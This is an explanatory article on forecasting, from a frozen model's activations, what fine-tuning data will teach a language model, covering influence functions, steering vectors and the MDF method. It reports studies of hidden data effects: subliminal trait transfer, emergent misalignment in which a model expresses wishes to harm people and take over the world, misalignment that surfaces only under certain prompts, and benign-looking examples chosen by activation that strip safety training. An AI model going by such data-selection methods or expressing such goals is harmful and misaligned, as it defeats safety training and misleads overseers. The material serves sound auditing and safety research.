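# Predicting what training data will teach a language model from the activations of a frozen model

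## Background: activations, fine-tuning and data with hidden effects

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a skill, a style or an organization's rules. Companies and researchers do it routinely, and it costs much less than the original training. But a model can learn more from a dataset than the people who made it intended. A team with a set of harmless-looking examples would therefore like to know, before training, what else the model will learn from them.

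Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, defined this question as a task called Data2Behavior. In one case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with downloadable weights and 14 billion parameters, on 8,747 examples that human annotators and language models had screened for any connection with Ronald Reagan. When asked about its favourite leader, the model named Reagan in 9.4% of its answers before the training and 98.4% afterwards.

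One proposed remedy is to run the dataset through the model without training it, average the intermediate numbers it computes (its activations), and look in that average for signs of how training would change the model.

### Activations and dataset means

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position in a text it computes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer works out an adjustment and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

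h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer computes. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) splits F into two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position by itself. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from the scores come the probabilities for the next token.

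An activation, or hidden state, is this vector at one chosen layer and one chosen position. Suppose a toy model used vectors of only three numbers, and three training examples gave these activations at layer 10, each at its last token:

- (1, 0, 4)
- (3, 2, 2)
- (2, 1, 0)

The dataset mean at that layer is the number-by-number average of the activations, which here is (2, 1, 2). For n examples with activations hᵢ, it is (1/n) Σ hᵢ. Three identical examples, each with the activation (2, 1, 2), would have the same mean, so the mean gives the centre of a dataset but not its spread. Real activation vectors are much longer, with 12,288 numbers in the largest version of GPT-3.

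There is more than one way to take such an average, and different ways can give different vectors for the same data. Wang and colleagues use the last token of each example, reasoning that its activation compresses everything before it, and compute a separate mean for every layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in a smaller Qwen model, first averages over all the tokens of a response.

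### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and a response. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make each token of the response more likely. Formally, it maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens yₜ of the response to a prompt x. This objective does not distinguish the intended lesson from anything else that makes the responses more probable.

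Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, and the one behind many of the experiments on hidden effects, is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA.

In practice, a constant rescales the product. The rank r is the inner dimension of the pair. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 197,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Training changes the sum even though W₀ stays fixed, so a model with a trained LoRA adapter is a different model from the original. "Frozen model" therefore means a model with no such additions, whose weights stay the same for the whole study.

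Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from comparisons. Each training item has one prompt and two responses, of which a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. Write r(y) for the logarithm of the probability of response y under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss on one pair is then

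−log σ( β [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. What matters in DPO data is thus the difference between the two responses. A quirk that only the chosen ones have can come through even if every response looks fine by itself.

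### Tools for reading and changing activations

A trait direction is a vector meant to represent a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built such directions from multiple-choice questions. They gave the model each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer, subtracted the second activation from the first, and averaged the differences over many questions. In the toy model, if the activations averaged (3, 1, 2) for the sycophantic answers and (1, 1, 2) for the others, the direction would be (2, 0, 0). The projection of an activation on a direction is how far the activation extends along that direction. This direction points along the first coordinate, so the projection of the dataset mean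 (2, 1, 2) is its first number, 2.

Steering means adding such a vector, multiplied by a scaling coefficient, to the activations while the model writes its answer. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert. The model wrote that this was a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added with a coefficient of 2, and declined to recommend the diet when the coefficient was −2. Larger coefficients made the text worse, so the researchers used a limited range.

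According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto a trait direction also predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. Predicting a response is much easier than predicting the effect of thousands of weight updates, but the measurement is the same.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs a label, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed probes and compared them to thermometers, because researchers train them separately and they don't change the model.

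A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each entry in the list is a feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers interpret a feature by finding the inputs on which its value is highest, and can test the interpretation by intervening along the feature's direction.

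The logit lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of tokens by skipping the remaining layers and applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on several models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

### Data that teaches more than it shows

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal from the output and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals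 in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on that Qwen model with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. With a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% at LoRA rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues had used. It reached 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The mechanism is in dispute, but a forecast based only on the dataset and the model before fine-tuning would miss these differences, because neither specifies the rank.

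The choice of student model also matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning occurs most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two share their base parameters, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the output is about. If so, the hidden effect depends on both the data and the model trained on it, which is a reason to examine that model's activations on the data as well as reading the data itself.

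Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, which is an example of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Someone who knows security can see what is wrong with the insecure code, but can't tell from reading it how broadly training on it will affect the model's behavior outside coding.

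The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions selected after the fact, and that the rate on 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Most of the frozen-model experiments use far smaller models, on which insecure code may have little broad effect to predict.

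The third case is older and needs no teacher and no flawed code. By 2023 researchers knew that ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's safety training, that is, its learned habit of refusing harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which examples were to blame. They took Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, removed anything explicitly harmful, and looked for the 100 examples whose last-token activations most resembled those of ten known harmful examples. Then they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on various sets of 100 and sent it 520 harmful requests:

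| Training data | Harmful requests fully answered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by activation | 71.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The examples selected by activations therefore did as much harm as openly harmful ones. The method worked less well on Dolly, another instruction set, where the examples it selected gave 31.8%, compared with 8.2% for random examples and 53.3% for examples selected by gradients (the weight changes each example would cause). The dangerous examples were also partly recognisable from their text, since many were lists, bullet points or maths problems. Randomly chosen maths data also did more harm than randomly chosen general instructions.

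Llama 2 is now a very old model, and the effect may be smaller in other models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on benign Alpaca instructions with no safety content, its rate of unsafe answers on their own test rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. In this case, a forecasting method has to detect a rise of about four points from an already high rate.

### Forecasting, finding examples and auditing

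Work on these effects has three aims that are easily confused. One is forecasting, which means estimating from a whole dataset and the current model how likely training is to produce some unintended behaviour. Wang and colleagues concentrate on this task, and a correct forecast can be more or less informative. Their panda dataset raised the model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%, while their Reagan dataset produced a rise of 89 percentage points. Predicting only an increase would be correct for both datasets but would omit its size, which is most of what the team would want to know.

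He and colleagues searched within a dataset for the examples responsible for harm, which helps a team decide what to delete. Such a search doesn't forecast whether a dataset will cause harm, because any scoring method ranks some example highest, even in a harmless dataset. A team could also have a perfect forecast for a dataset of a million rows without knowing which rows to remove.

Auditing starts after fine-tuning. Egan and colleagues fine-tune one base model on several datasets from the same suspect teacher, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and search for a direction that all the updates share. In their experiments, this recovered the teacher's favourite animal without anyone specifying what to look for. The method uses changes in weights, not activations, and it needs several finished training runs, an expense that a forecast is supposed to avoid.

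An auditor can also question the trained model, but its answers may be falsely reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. In standard tests, they looked aligned at every proportion of insecure code. Under a system prompt about coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. Forecasters have the same problem because they check their predictions against similar tests. On the standard test, a forecast of misalignment for one of these mixtures would have counted as a false alarm.

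## Theory: why an average activation might predict the effect of training

A dataset's mean activation is computed before the model is trained. Using it to predict how training will change the model requires a reason to think that an example's activation in the frozen model carries information about how the example will alter the weights. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives such a reason for single examples. It starts with a mathematically precise question about retraining, then simplifies the answer until it depends only on activations.

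### From retraining to a projection

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over a dataset, and that one example z then counts slightly more, by an amount ε. Where does the minimum move? The gradient of the total loss is zero at a minimum. Requiring it to be zero again after the change gives, to first order,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole dataset, describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change in parameters larger in directions where the loss is flat and smaller in directions where a change would worsen the fit to the other examples. The minus sign is there because training reduces the loss, so giving z extra weight moves the parameters against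 the gradient, towards values that make z more likely.

Any quantity φ that depends smoothly on the weights changes with them, and the influence function gives the rate:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Researchers usually take φ to be the loss on a test answer. Kowal and colleagues object that a single answer contains many incidental words, so scores computed from it tend to favour examples with similar wording. They instead use the projection of an activation on a trait direction, φ = v · h(x_test), where x_test is a test prompt. A positive influence then means that more weight on z would push the activation on that prompt further along the trait direction.

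The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but a language model's loss is not convex. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes testing the predictions by changing how much each example counts, retraining, and correlating the real outcomes with the predicted ones. How well they match depends on the training recipe. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of large language models have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. The simplified scores below therefore approximate influence estimates that are themselves uncertain.

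The Hessian H has as many rows as the model has weights, so researchers can only approximate its inverse, and even that takes a lot of computation. Kowal and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇φ · ∇L(z) and discards the curvature. For instance, if two weights have curvatures of 4 and 0.25 and a training example's gradient is (1, 1), the full formula gives a weight change in the direction (−0.25, −4), while the simplified one gives (−1, −1).

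One advantage of the simplified formula for forecasting is that it gives the change in the trait projection after one small step of plain gradient descent on z, starting from any model. The original formula describes a model that has finished training, which a forecaster doesn't have.

But people mostly fine-tune language models with Adam or a relative of it, which, unlike plain gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that students picked up the teacher's trait from number sequences when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. A small fraction of the LoRA parameters had outsized gradients, which swamped the trait's signal until Adam scaled them down. A theory that treats all weights alike would therefore describe plain gradient descent, which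 did not transfer the trait.

**Dropping the test prompt.** A weight change reaches the trait projection through the activation at the chosen layer. Write J for the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in that activation changes with each weight, and g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation itself. The chain rule then turns the influence into

−v · M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.

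M describes how what the model learns from the training text carries over to the test prompt. For a single linear layer, M is the identity matrix multiplied by the dot product of the two inputs. A training example therefore has a large effect on prompts whose input vectors resemble its own, and none on prompts whose input vectors are orthogonal to it. In a deep network, M also mixes directions, so a push along one trait's direction can partly become a shift along another's.

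Kowal and colleagues set M to the identity too, because Jacobians take a lot of compute. The test prompt then disappears from the formula, so the predicted effect is the same for every prompt. This is a serious limitation for models whose misalignment shows only under some prompts, such as the DeepSeek-V3.1 versions described earlier.

**Replacing the gradient with a difference of activations.** What remains is −v · g. The vector −g points the way the activation would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activation on the training response y minus the activation on the response y′ that the model itself writes to the same prompt x. The result is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already used in their 2025 work on persona vectors:

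v · [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)].

Kowal and colleagues argue for this substitution informally but do not prove it. The case for it is good at the last layer. If we ignore the final normalisation, −g at a given position there equals the unembedding vector of the correct next token minus the average unembedding vector of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. This is the difference between the training token and the model's own prediction. In the middle layers, where researchers usually measure traits, the substitution is only an analogy, because the activation from reading a flattering sentence may differ from the one that would have led the model to write it.

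The published derivation also contains two sign errors that cancel. It drops the minus sign after the first equation, and a later equation matches the gradient, instead of its negative, with the step towards the training response. The projection difference therefore has the right sign, but using the previous line to score data by v · g would rank the data in reverse order.

Each item in a DPO dataset already contains a rejected response to subtract. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the resulting directions need not agree across a dataset. The gap between the log-probabilities of two candidate next tokens is linear in the final activation, so there is one exact direction in which to push the activation, but another pair of tokens has another direction. For longer responses, this linear relation is exact only at the position where the two responses first diverge.

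The vector filter drops the model's own response and keeps only v · h(x, y). The model no longer has to write an answer to every prompt, which cut the time for 1,000 examples from 142 seconds to 57 in Kowal and colleagues' timing. But dropping the response also removes the baseline. An example can lie far along the trait direction because it would teach the trait, or because the model already answers that way and has nothing to learn from it.

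Each of these scores is for a single example. Because projection is linear, the average score over a dataset equals the projection of the dataset's mean activation.

### An example with two datasets

Let activations have two numbers, and let v = (1, 0) stand for sycophancy. Two datasets give the following averages:

| | Mean activation, training responses | Mean activation, model's own responses | Vector filter | Projection difference |
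|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (2.0, 5.0) | (1.8, 5.0) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Dataset B | (1.0, 5.0) | (0.2, 5.0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The vector filter ranks dataset A first, but the projection difference ranks dataset B first. Dataset A might consist of kind replies to people who have shared their poems. The model already flatters people in that situation, so training on A would change little. Dataset B might contain technical questions that the model would answer drily, paired with training responses that praise the questioner. If the derivation is roughly right, B is the dataset to worry about, even though its responses are half as sycophantic by the filter's measure.

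### The component that all activations share

The second number is 5.0 everywhere, so it does not distinguish A from B, or the training responses from the model's own. Yet it accounts for 86% of the squared length of A's mean and 96% of B's. The two means therefore have a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Injecting A's mean into the model would push the activations two and a half times as far along the second number's direction as along the trait's.

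Real activations have such an offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model the activation on example i as

hᵢ = αᵢ f + b + noise,

where f represents what the dataset has in common, αᵢ is how strongly example i shows it, and b is a vector common to all the model's activations. If the noise averages out, the dataset mean tends to αf + b, with α now the average strength. Adding more data does nothing to remove b. Mean-centring does: it estimates b as the average activation over general text and subtracts it.

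Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and looked up the tokens closest to each average. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". Centring also improved steering, though not at every layer. On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, GPT-J-6B averaged 29.2% with uncentred vectors at one layer and 45.7% with centred ones.

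Most of b cancels when researchers subtract one average from another to construct a trait direction, which is why the second coordinate of v is zero here. The cancellation is rarely perfect. If v were (0.98, 0.2), a dataset at (0, 5.0), which contains no sycophancy, would score 1.0 on the vector filter. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy by itself. Comparing datasets helps if b is equally large in all of them, which may not be true when their texts differ in length or format. The projection difference is safer because both of its terms include b.

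Centring has a different effect from subtracting the model's own responses. It removes what all text shares but leaves in whatever the model already does on these particular prompts. If general text averages (0.5, 5.0), the centred means are (1.5, 0) for A and (0.5, 0) for B. This removes the 5.0, but A still ranks first. Centring also leaves in the subject and layout of the data. In a dataset of number sequences, every example consists of numbers, and this part of the "noise" does not average out.

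### What averaging does to rare examples

In datasets A and B, the whole dataset shifted together. If instead 95% of a dataset consists of responses the model might have written itself, and the other 5% lie 0.8 further along the trait direction, the mean shift is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. That is a fifth of the shift in dataset A, which was nearly harmless.

Detecting a shift of 0.04 depends partly on the amount of data. If the projection differences of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01, small enough to detect the shift. With 400 examples, the standard error is 0.05, too large to detect it reliably. More data does not remove systematic differences, though. If the training responses are slightly longer than the model's own, and the extra length moves the projection by 0.04, a larger dataset will measure the shift more precisely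 without showing that length caused it.

The mean would also be 0.04 if every example shifted by 0.04, or if 10% shifted by 0.8 and another 5% shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. Training on these three datasets might well have different effects. A single gradient step averages over examples just as the mean does, so the other examples dilute the unusual 5% at first, but this may not last. The gradient is close to zero on average for responses the model would have written anyway, while the unusual 5% keep changing the model until it has learned them. The final effect can therefore be far larger than 0.04 suggests.

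Averaging works well when every example carries a little of the signal. Blank and colleagues found this in number sequences generated by a teacher whose activations they had steered with a fixed vector. The gradients at the student's activations had a small component along that vector, and it was consistent across examples. An average over thousands of sequences might therefore reveal the teacher's steering, even though no single sequence would.

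### Fine-tuning as the addition of a constant vector

The derivation covers one small step, and behaviour after fine-tuning depends on hundreds or thousands of them. To get from a dataset's average to a model's future answers, one more assumption is necessary: that the whole training run amounts to adding roughly the same vector c to the activations, whatever the prompt,

h_after(x) ≈ h_before(x) + c.

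If this holds, adding a suitable vector to a frozen model's activations makes the model behave like the trained one, and omitting the test prompt from the formula does little harm.

For small weight changes, the assumption follows partly from calculus. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) multiplies a weight update by a strength s and expands the activation around s = 0. To first order, the update adds a vector to the activation, and this vector differs between prompts. The single vector that best approximates them all, in the least-squares sense, is their average over a set of prompts. Ignoring the higher-order terms introduces an error that grows with the square of s. Using the same vector for every prompt adds a further error, which grows with how widely the prompts' activations are spread and how quickly the added vector changes between them.

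Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare changing a feed-forward network's weights with shifting its activations in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. A small change to the weights has the same effect as a small shift of the network's input, apart from one term that a shift of the output can account for. They also prove that weight updates and activation shifts can each express functions that the other cannot. The shifts in their analysis may depend on the input, which makes them more flexible than a constant shift.

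The first direct evidence for a constant came from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (a different Wang from the one behind Data2Behavior). They studied tasks in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that no training example states. In one, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the risky option in various scenarios and then had to identify itself as a risk-taker. They trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens each of a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had cosines close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter's additions lay along nearly the same line in both texts.

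They then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector. A vector averaged from the adapter's additions still produced the generalisation, though less reliably. A vector trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on every task except a backdoor task, on which LoRA also failed. For two of the tasks, however, they added the vector only at the tokens of a code name such as "City 12345", which is a narrower intervention than adding it on every prompt.

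Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran a much broader test in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained LoRA adapters on 18 models and 26 benchmarks, and split what each adapter adds into its average over inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. With only the average, the models kept about 85% of the improvement. They kept 74% when the task was an arbitrary rule that a model cannot know beforehand, such as a letter cipher. Full fine-tuning changed the activations in much the same way.

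The high cosines in both studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Gröger and colleagues also measured adapters with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the question-answering and reasoning tasks, the change these adapters caused for each input had a cosine of 0.84 with the average change, against 0.91 for trained adapters. An adapter multiplies its input by a matrix, so if all inputs share a large component b, the outputs will share one too. Tests in which researchers keep or remove the constant part are stronger evidence, and their results are more mixed. On the same tasks, models kept 61% of the improvement without the constant part, and between 75% and 84% when the researchers removed it in other ways. So a constant is often sufficient, but it isn't the only thing that training changes. The pattern also varies with the training method. Blank and colleagues found that students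 absorbed a teacher's vector less consistently under full fine-tuning than under LoRA.

The larger difficulty for forecasting is that c averages the changes in activations, while a dataset mean averages activations from before the change. Even if training adds a constant, that constant need not resemble the dataset mean. Gröger and colleagues trained constants and compared them with vectors extracted from the unmodified model by three standard methods, after choosing the best strength for each. Across nine behaviours, average adherence was 0.68 for the trained constants and 0.17 for the best extracted vectors. All three extraction methods are more refined than an uncentred mean.

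The effect of trained constants also depends on their strength and angle. They kept at least half of their effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times their trained size, and when rotated by up to about 50 degrees. In the worked example, the uncentred means of A and B lie further than that from the sycophancy direction, at 68 and 79 degrees. The adapters kept 83% of their gain when active only on the prompt's tokens and 12% when active only on the answer's tokens, which counts against injecting a vector only while the model generates its answer.

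Wang, Engels and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same gap. For a code name that stands for London, the natural guess at the learned vector is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on the code name. The learned vectors had very low cosines with such guesses, and vectors from different random seeds had low cosines with each other. Yet injecting these guesses in early layers also worked. Many different vectors can apparently produce the same behaviour. So a dataset mean might yield a correct forecast when injected even if its direction is very different from that of the change training would make, and comparing directions alone could miss this.

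### Whether directions from before training still apply after it

A trait direction is extracted from the starting model but used to predict how the trained model will behave, so it matters whether the direction still works after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this over far more training than any fine-tuning run involves. The paper extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from published pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Directions from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. The result mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but its early directions for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

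A direction extracted just before fine-tuning should therefore usually remain usable afterwards, though the amount of behaviour it produces may change. In OLMo-3, moving activations a given distance along the evil or sycophancy vector produced much less of that behaviour after the DPO stage than before it. Supervised fine-tuning had not caused such a drop.

Training on different datasets can also move a model's activations in the same direction. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from four chat models, then tracked the activations along them during fine-tuning. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless and harmful datasets moved the activations in somewhat different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, harmless maths problems and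 harmful medical advice moved them in practically the same direction and differed only in how far. For those two models, even a perfect forecast of the direction would not distinguish the maths from the medical advice. The distance depends partly on the learning rate and the number of training steps, which cannot be inferred from activations recorded before training.

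## Injecting a dataset's average activation into a frozen model

The theory does not settle whether adding a dataset's mean activation to a frozen model's activations would change the model's answers the way training on the dataset does. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which they offer as a first solution to the Data2Behavior task.

The task is to estimate, from a training set and a starting model, the expected rate of some unintended behaviour after training, such as the share of answers that name a particular politician. The training recipe is not an input, so the forecast is the same for every learning rate and LoRA rank. Wang and colleagues also define the task for single examples, but leave it to future work.

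### How MDF works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the frozen model and record the activation of its last token at every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset, separately at each layer. Call the mean at layer ℓ m(ℓ).
3. Ask the frozen model a test question. While it answers, replace the activation a(ℓ) at every layer with a(ℓ) + α·m(ℓ), where α is the scaling coefficient.
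4. Sample several answers and score them, for example by counting how many name the panda as a favourite animal. The resulting rate is the forecast.

In the toy model from the background section, the dataset mean was (2, 1, 2). If a test question produces the activation (1, 0, 1) at that layer, injecting the mean with α = 1 changes the activation to (3, 1, 3), and injecting it with α = 2 changes the activation to (5, 2, 5).

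In a real model the additions accumulate, because the residual stream is a running total. What MDF adds at the first layer is still there at the second, where MDF adds another mean. After dozens of layers, even α = 1 has added far more than one dataset mean to the residual stream. This probably explains why Qwen3-14B mostly produced repetitive nonsense at a coefficient as small as α = 3. Wang and colleagues injected at every layer to avoid tuning the choice of layer.

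### No opposing examples

MDF looks like ordinary steering, but it uses no contrast: it averages the training data and subtracts nothing.

The method doesn't need contrasting pairs, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage. Someone would have to write or collect those pairs separately from the training data, and a team that doesn't know what its dataset hides can't write pairs for it.

The drawback is that the injected vector still contains the shared offset b. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring for this situation, in which a researcher has a dataset that shows a behaviour and no obvious opposite to subtract, but MDF does not use it. Wang and colleagues had something better than general text to subtract, because they compared their biased datasets with normal ones in the same format. Subtracting the normal mean from the biased mean would have cancelled the offset and most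 of the effect of the format.

Injection before training can predict training results well when the vector is a contrast. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how a system prompt declaring love for the animal shifted a frozen model's activations compared with a neutral prompt. They injected this shift into the same frozen model and recorded how often it then named the animal. Separately, they trained students on number sequences from a teacher with that system prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the steered model's rate and the trained student's rate had a correlation of 0.752. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, steering had no effect and the students did not acquire the preference. Steering also predicted a preference for peacocks, which the student lacked after two passes through the data but showed after ten.

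That forecast needs the teacher's system prompt, which someone with only the dataset doesn't have. MDF depends on the dataset mean being an adequate substitute, and there is some evidence that it isn't. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) looked for the teacher's bias in data from steered teachers and found a linear correlation in the average gradients but none in the activations.

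### The preference experiments

Wang and colleagues tested MDF on four hidden preferences. The panda data are number sequences from a teacher whose system prompt told it to love pandas. The data for Reagan, the UK and New York come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning across models*. For these, Gemma 3 12B answered everyday Alpaca prompts as concisely as possible while imbuing the answers with love for the target. References to the target were removed with about a hundred search patterns. A language model then scored each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment, and any answer that scored above zero even once was discarded.

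The surviving answers look normal, but the paper acknowledges that the setup "isn't strictly subliminal". Answers in the New York data, for instance, emphasize better public transit as a solution to climate change. Some of the signal is therefore in the meaning of the text. The signal also worked on several different models, while subliminal signals in number sequences usually don't.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset with LoRA for three passes. They then asked variants of the question about a favourite animal, leader or place, collected ten answers to each, and counted those that named the target. The table gives the percentages, along with those for the normal datasets and for three baselines: a keyword search, GPT-4o as a judge of the data, and injecting a random vector.

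| Qwen3-14B | Panda | New York | Reagan | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.4 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on biased data | 30.0 | 3.4 | 98.4 | 11.2 |
| MDF forecast, biased data | 25.8 | 83.0 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| Keyword search | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random vector | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned on normal data | 13.4 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
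| MDF forecast, normal data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The panda and UK forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast of 22% has the right direction but is far too low, since the model names Reagan almost every time after training. For New York, MDF forecast a rise, but the rate fell sharply.

MDF's forecasts for four datasets make it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' claim that it captures both the direction and the magnitude of the change. It forecast rises of 12.4, 7.2, 12.6 and 7.6 points, while the real changes were +16.6, −72.4, +89.0 and +5.8. MDF predicted roughly the same moderate increase for every dataset, and it came close where the real change was also moderate. Its average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change.

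Wang and colleagues call the fall in the New York rate an anomaly and leave it for later work. The hidden preference can't be the cause, because training on the normal data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. Training on the biased data left the rate 2.6 percentage points higher than training on the normal data did.

The scoring may explain this. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B in thinking mode and included its written reasoning when they searched for the target's name. A model reasoning about its favourite place will often mention New York as a candidate, even if it answers something else. Training on very short answers could shorten the reasoning and remove the mention. The LessWrong post, which used the same model and the same kind of question, reports that mentions of each target started at roughly zero. If this guess is right, the 75.8% mostly didn't reflect a preference, and MDF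 missed a change in how the model reasons. Scoring only the final answers would show whether the scoring is responsible.

Counting names also misses responses closely related to the target. In the LessWrong post, models trained on the New York data sometimes called their favourite place "the concrete jungle", and some trained on the UK data developed a love of Ireland, but the count included neither.

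### What the baselines were up against

Wang and colleagues conclude from the rows of zeros that neither a keyword filter nor a language model can detect the risk from the data. For Reagan, the UK and New York, this result was almost guaranteed, because the datasets had already been filtered by keyword and by a language-model judge, and the baselines were another keyword filter and another language-model judge. The GPT-4o judge did have helpful instructions, which explained subliminal learning and listed themes to look for, such as taxes and free markets.

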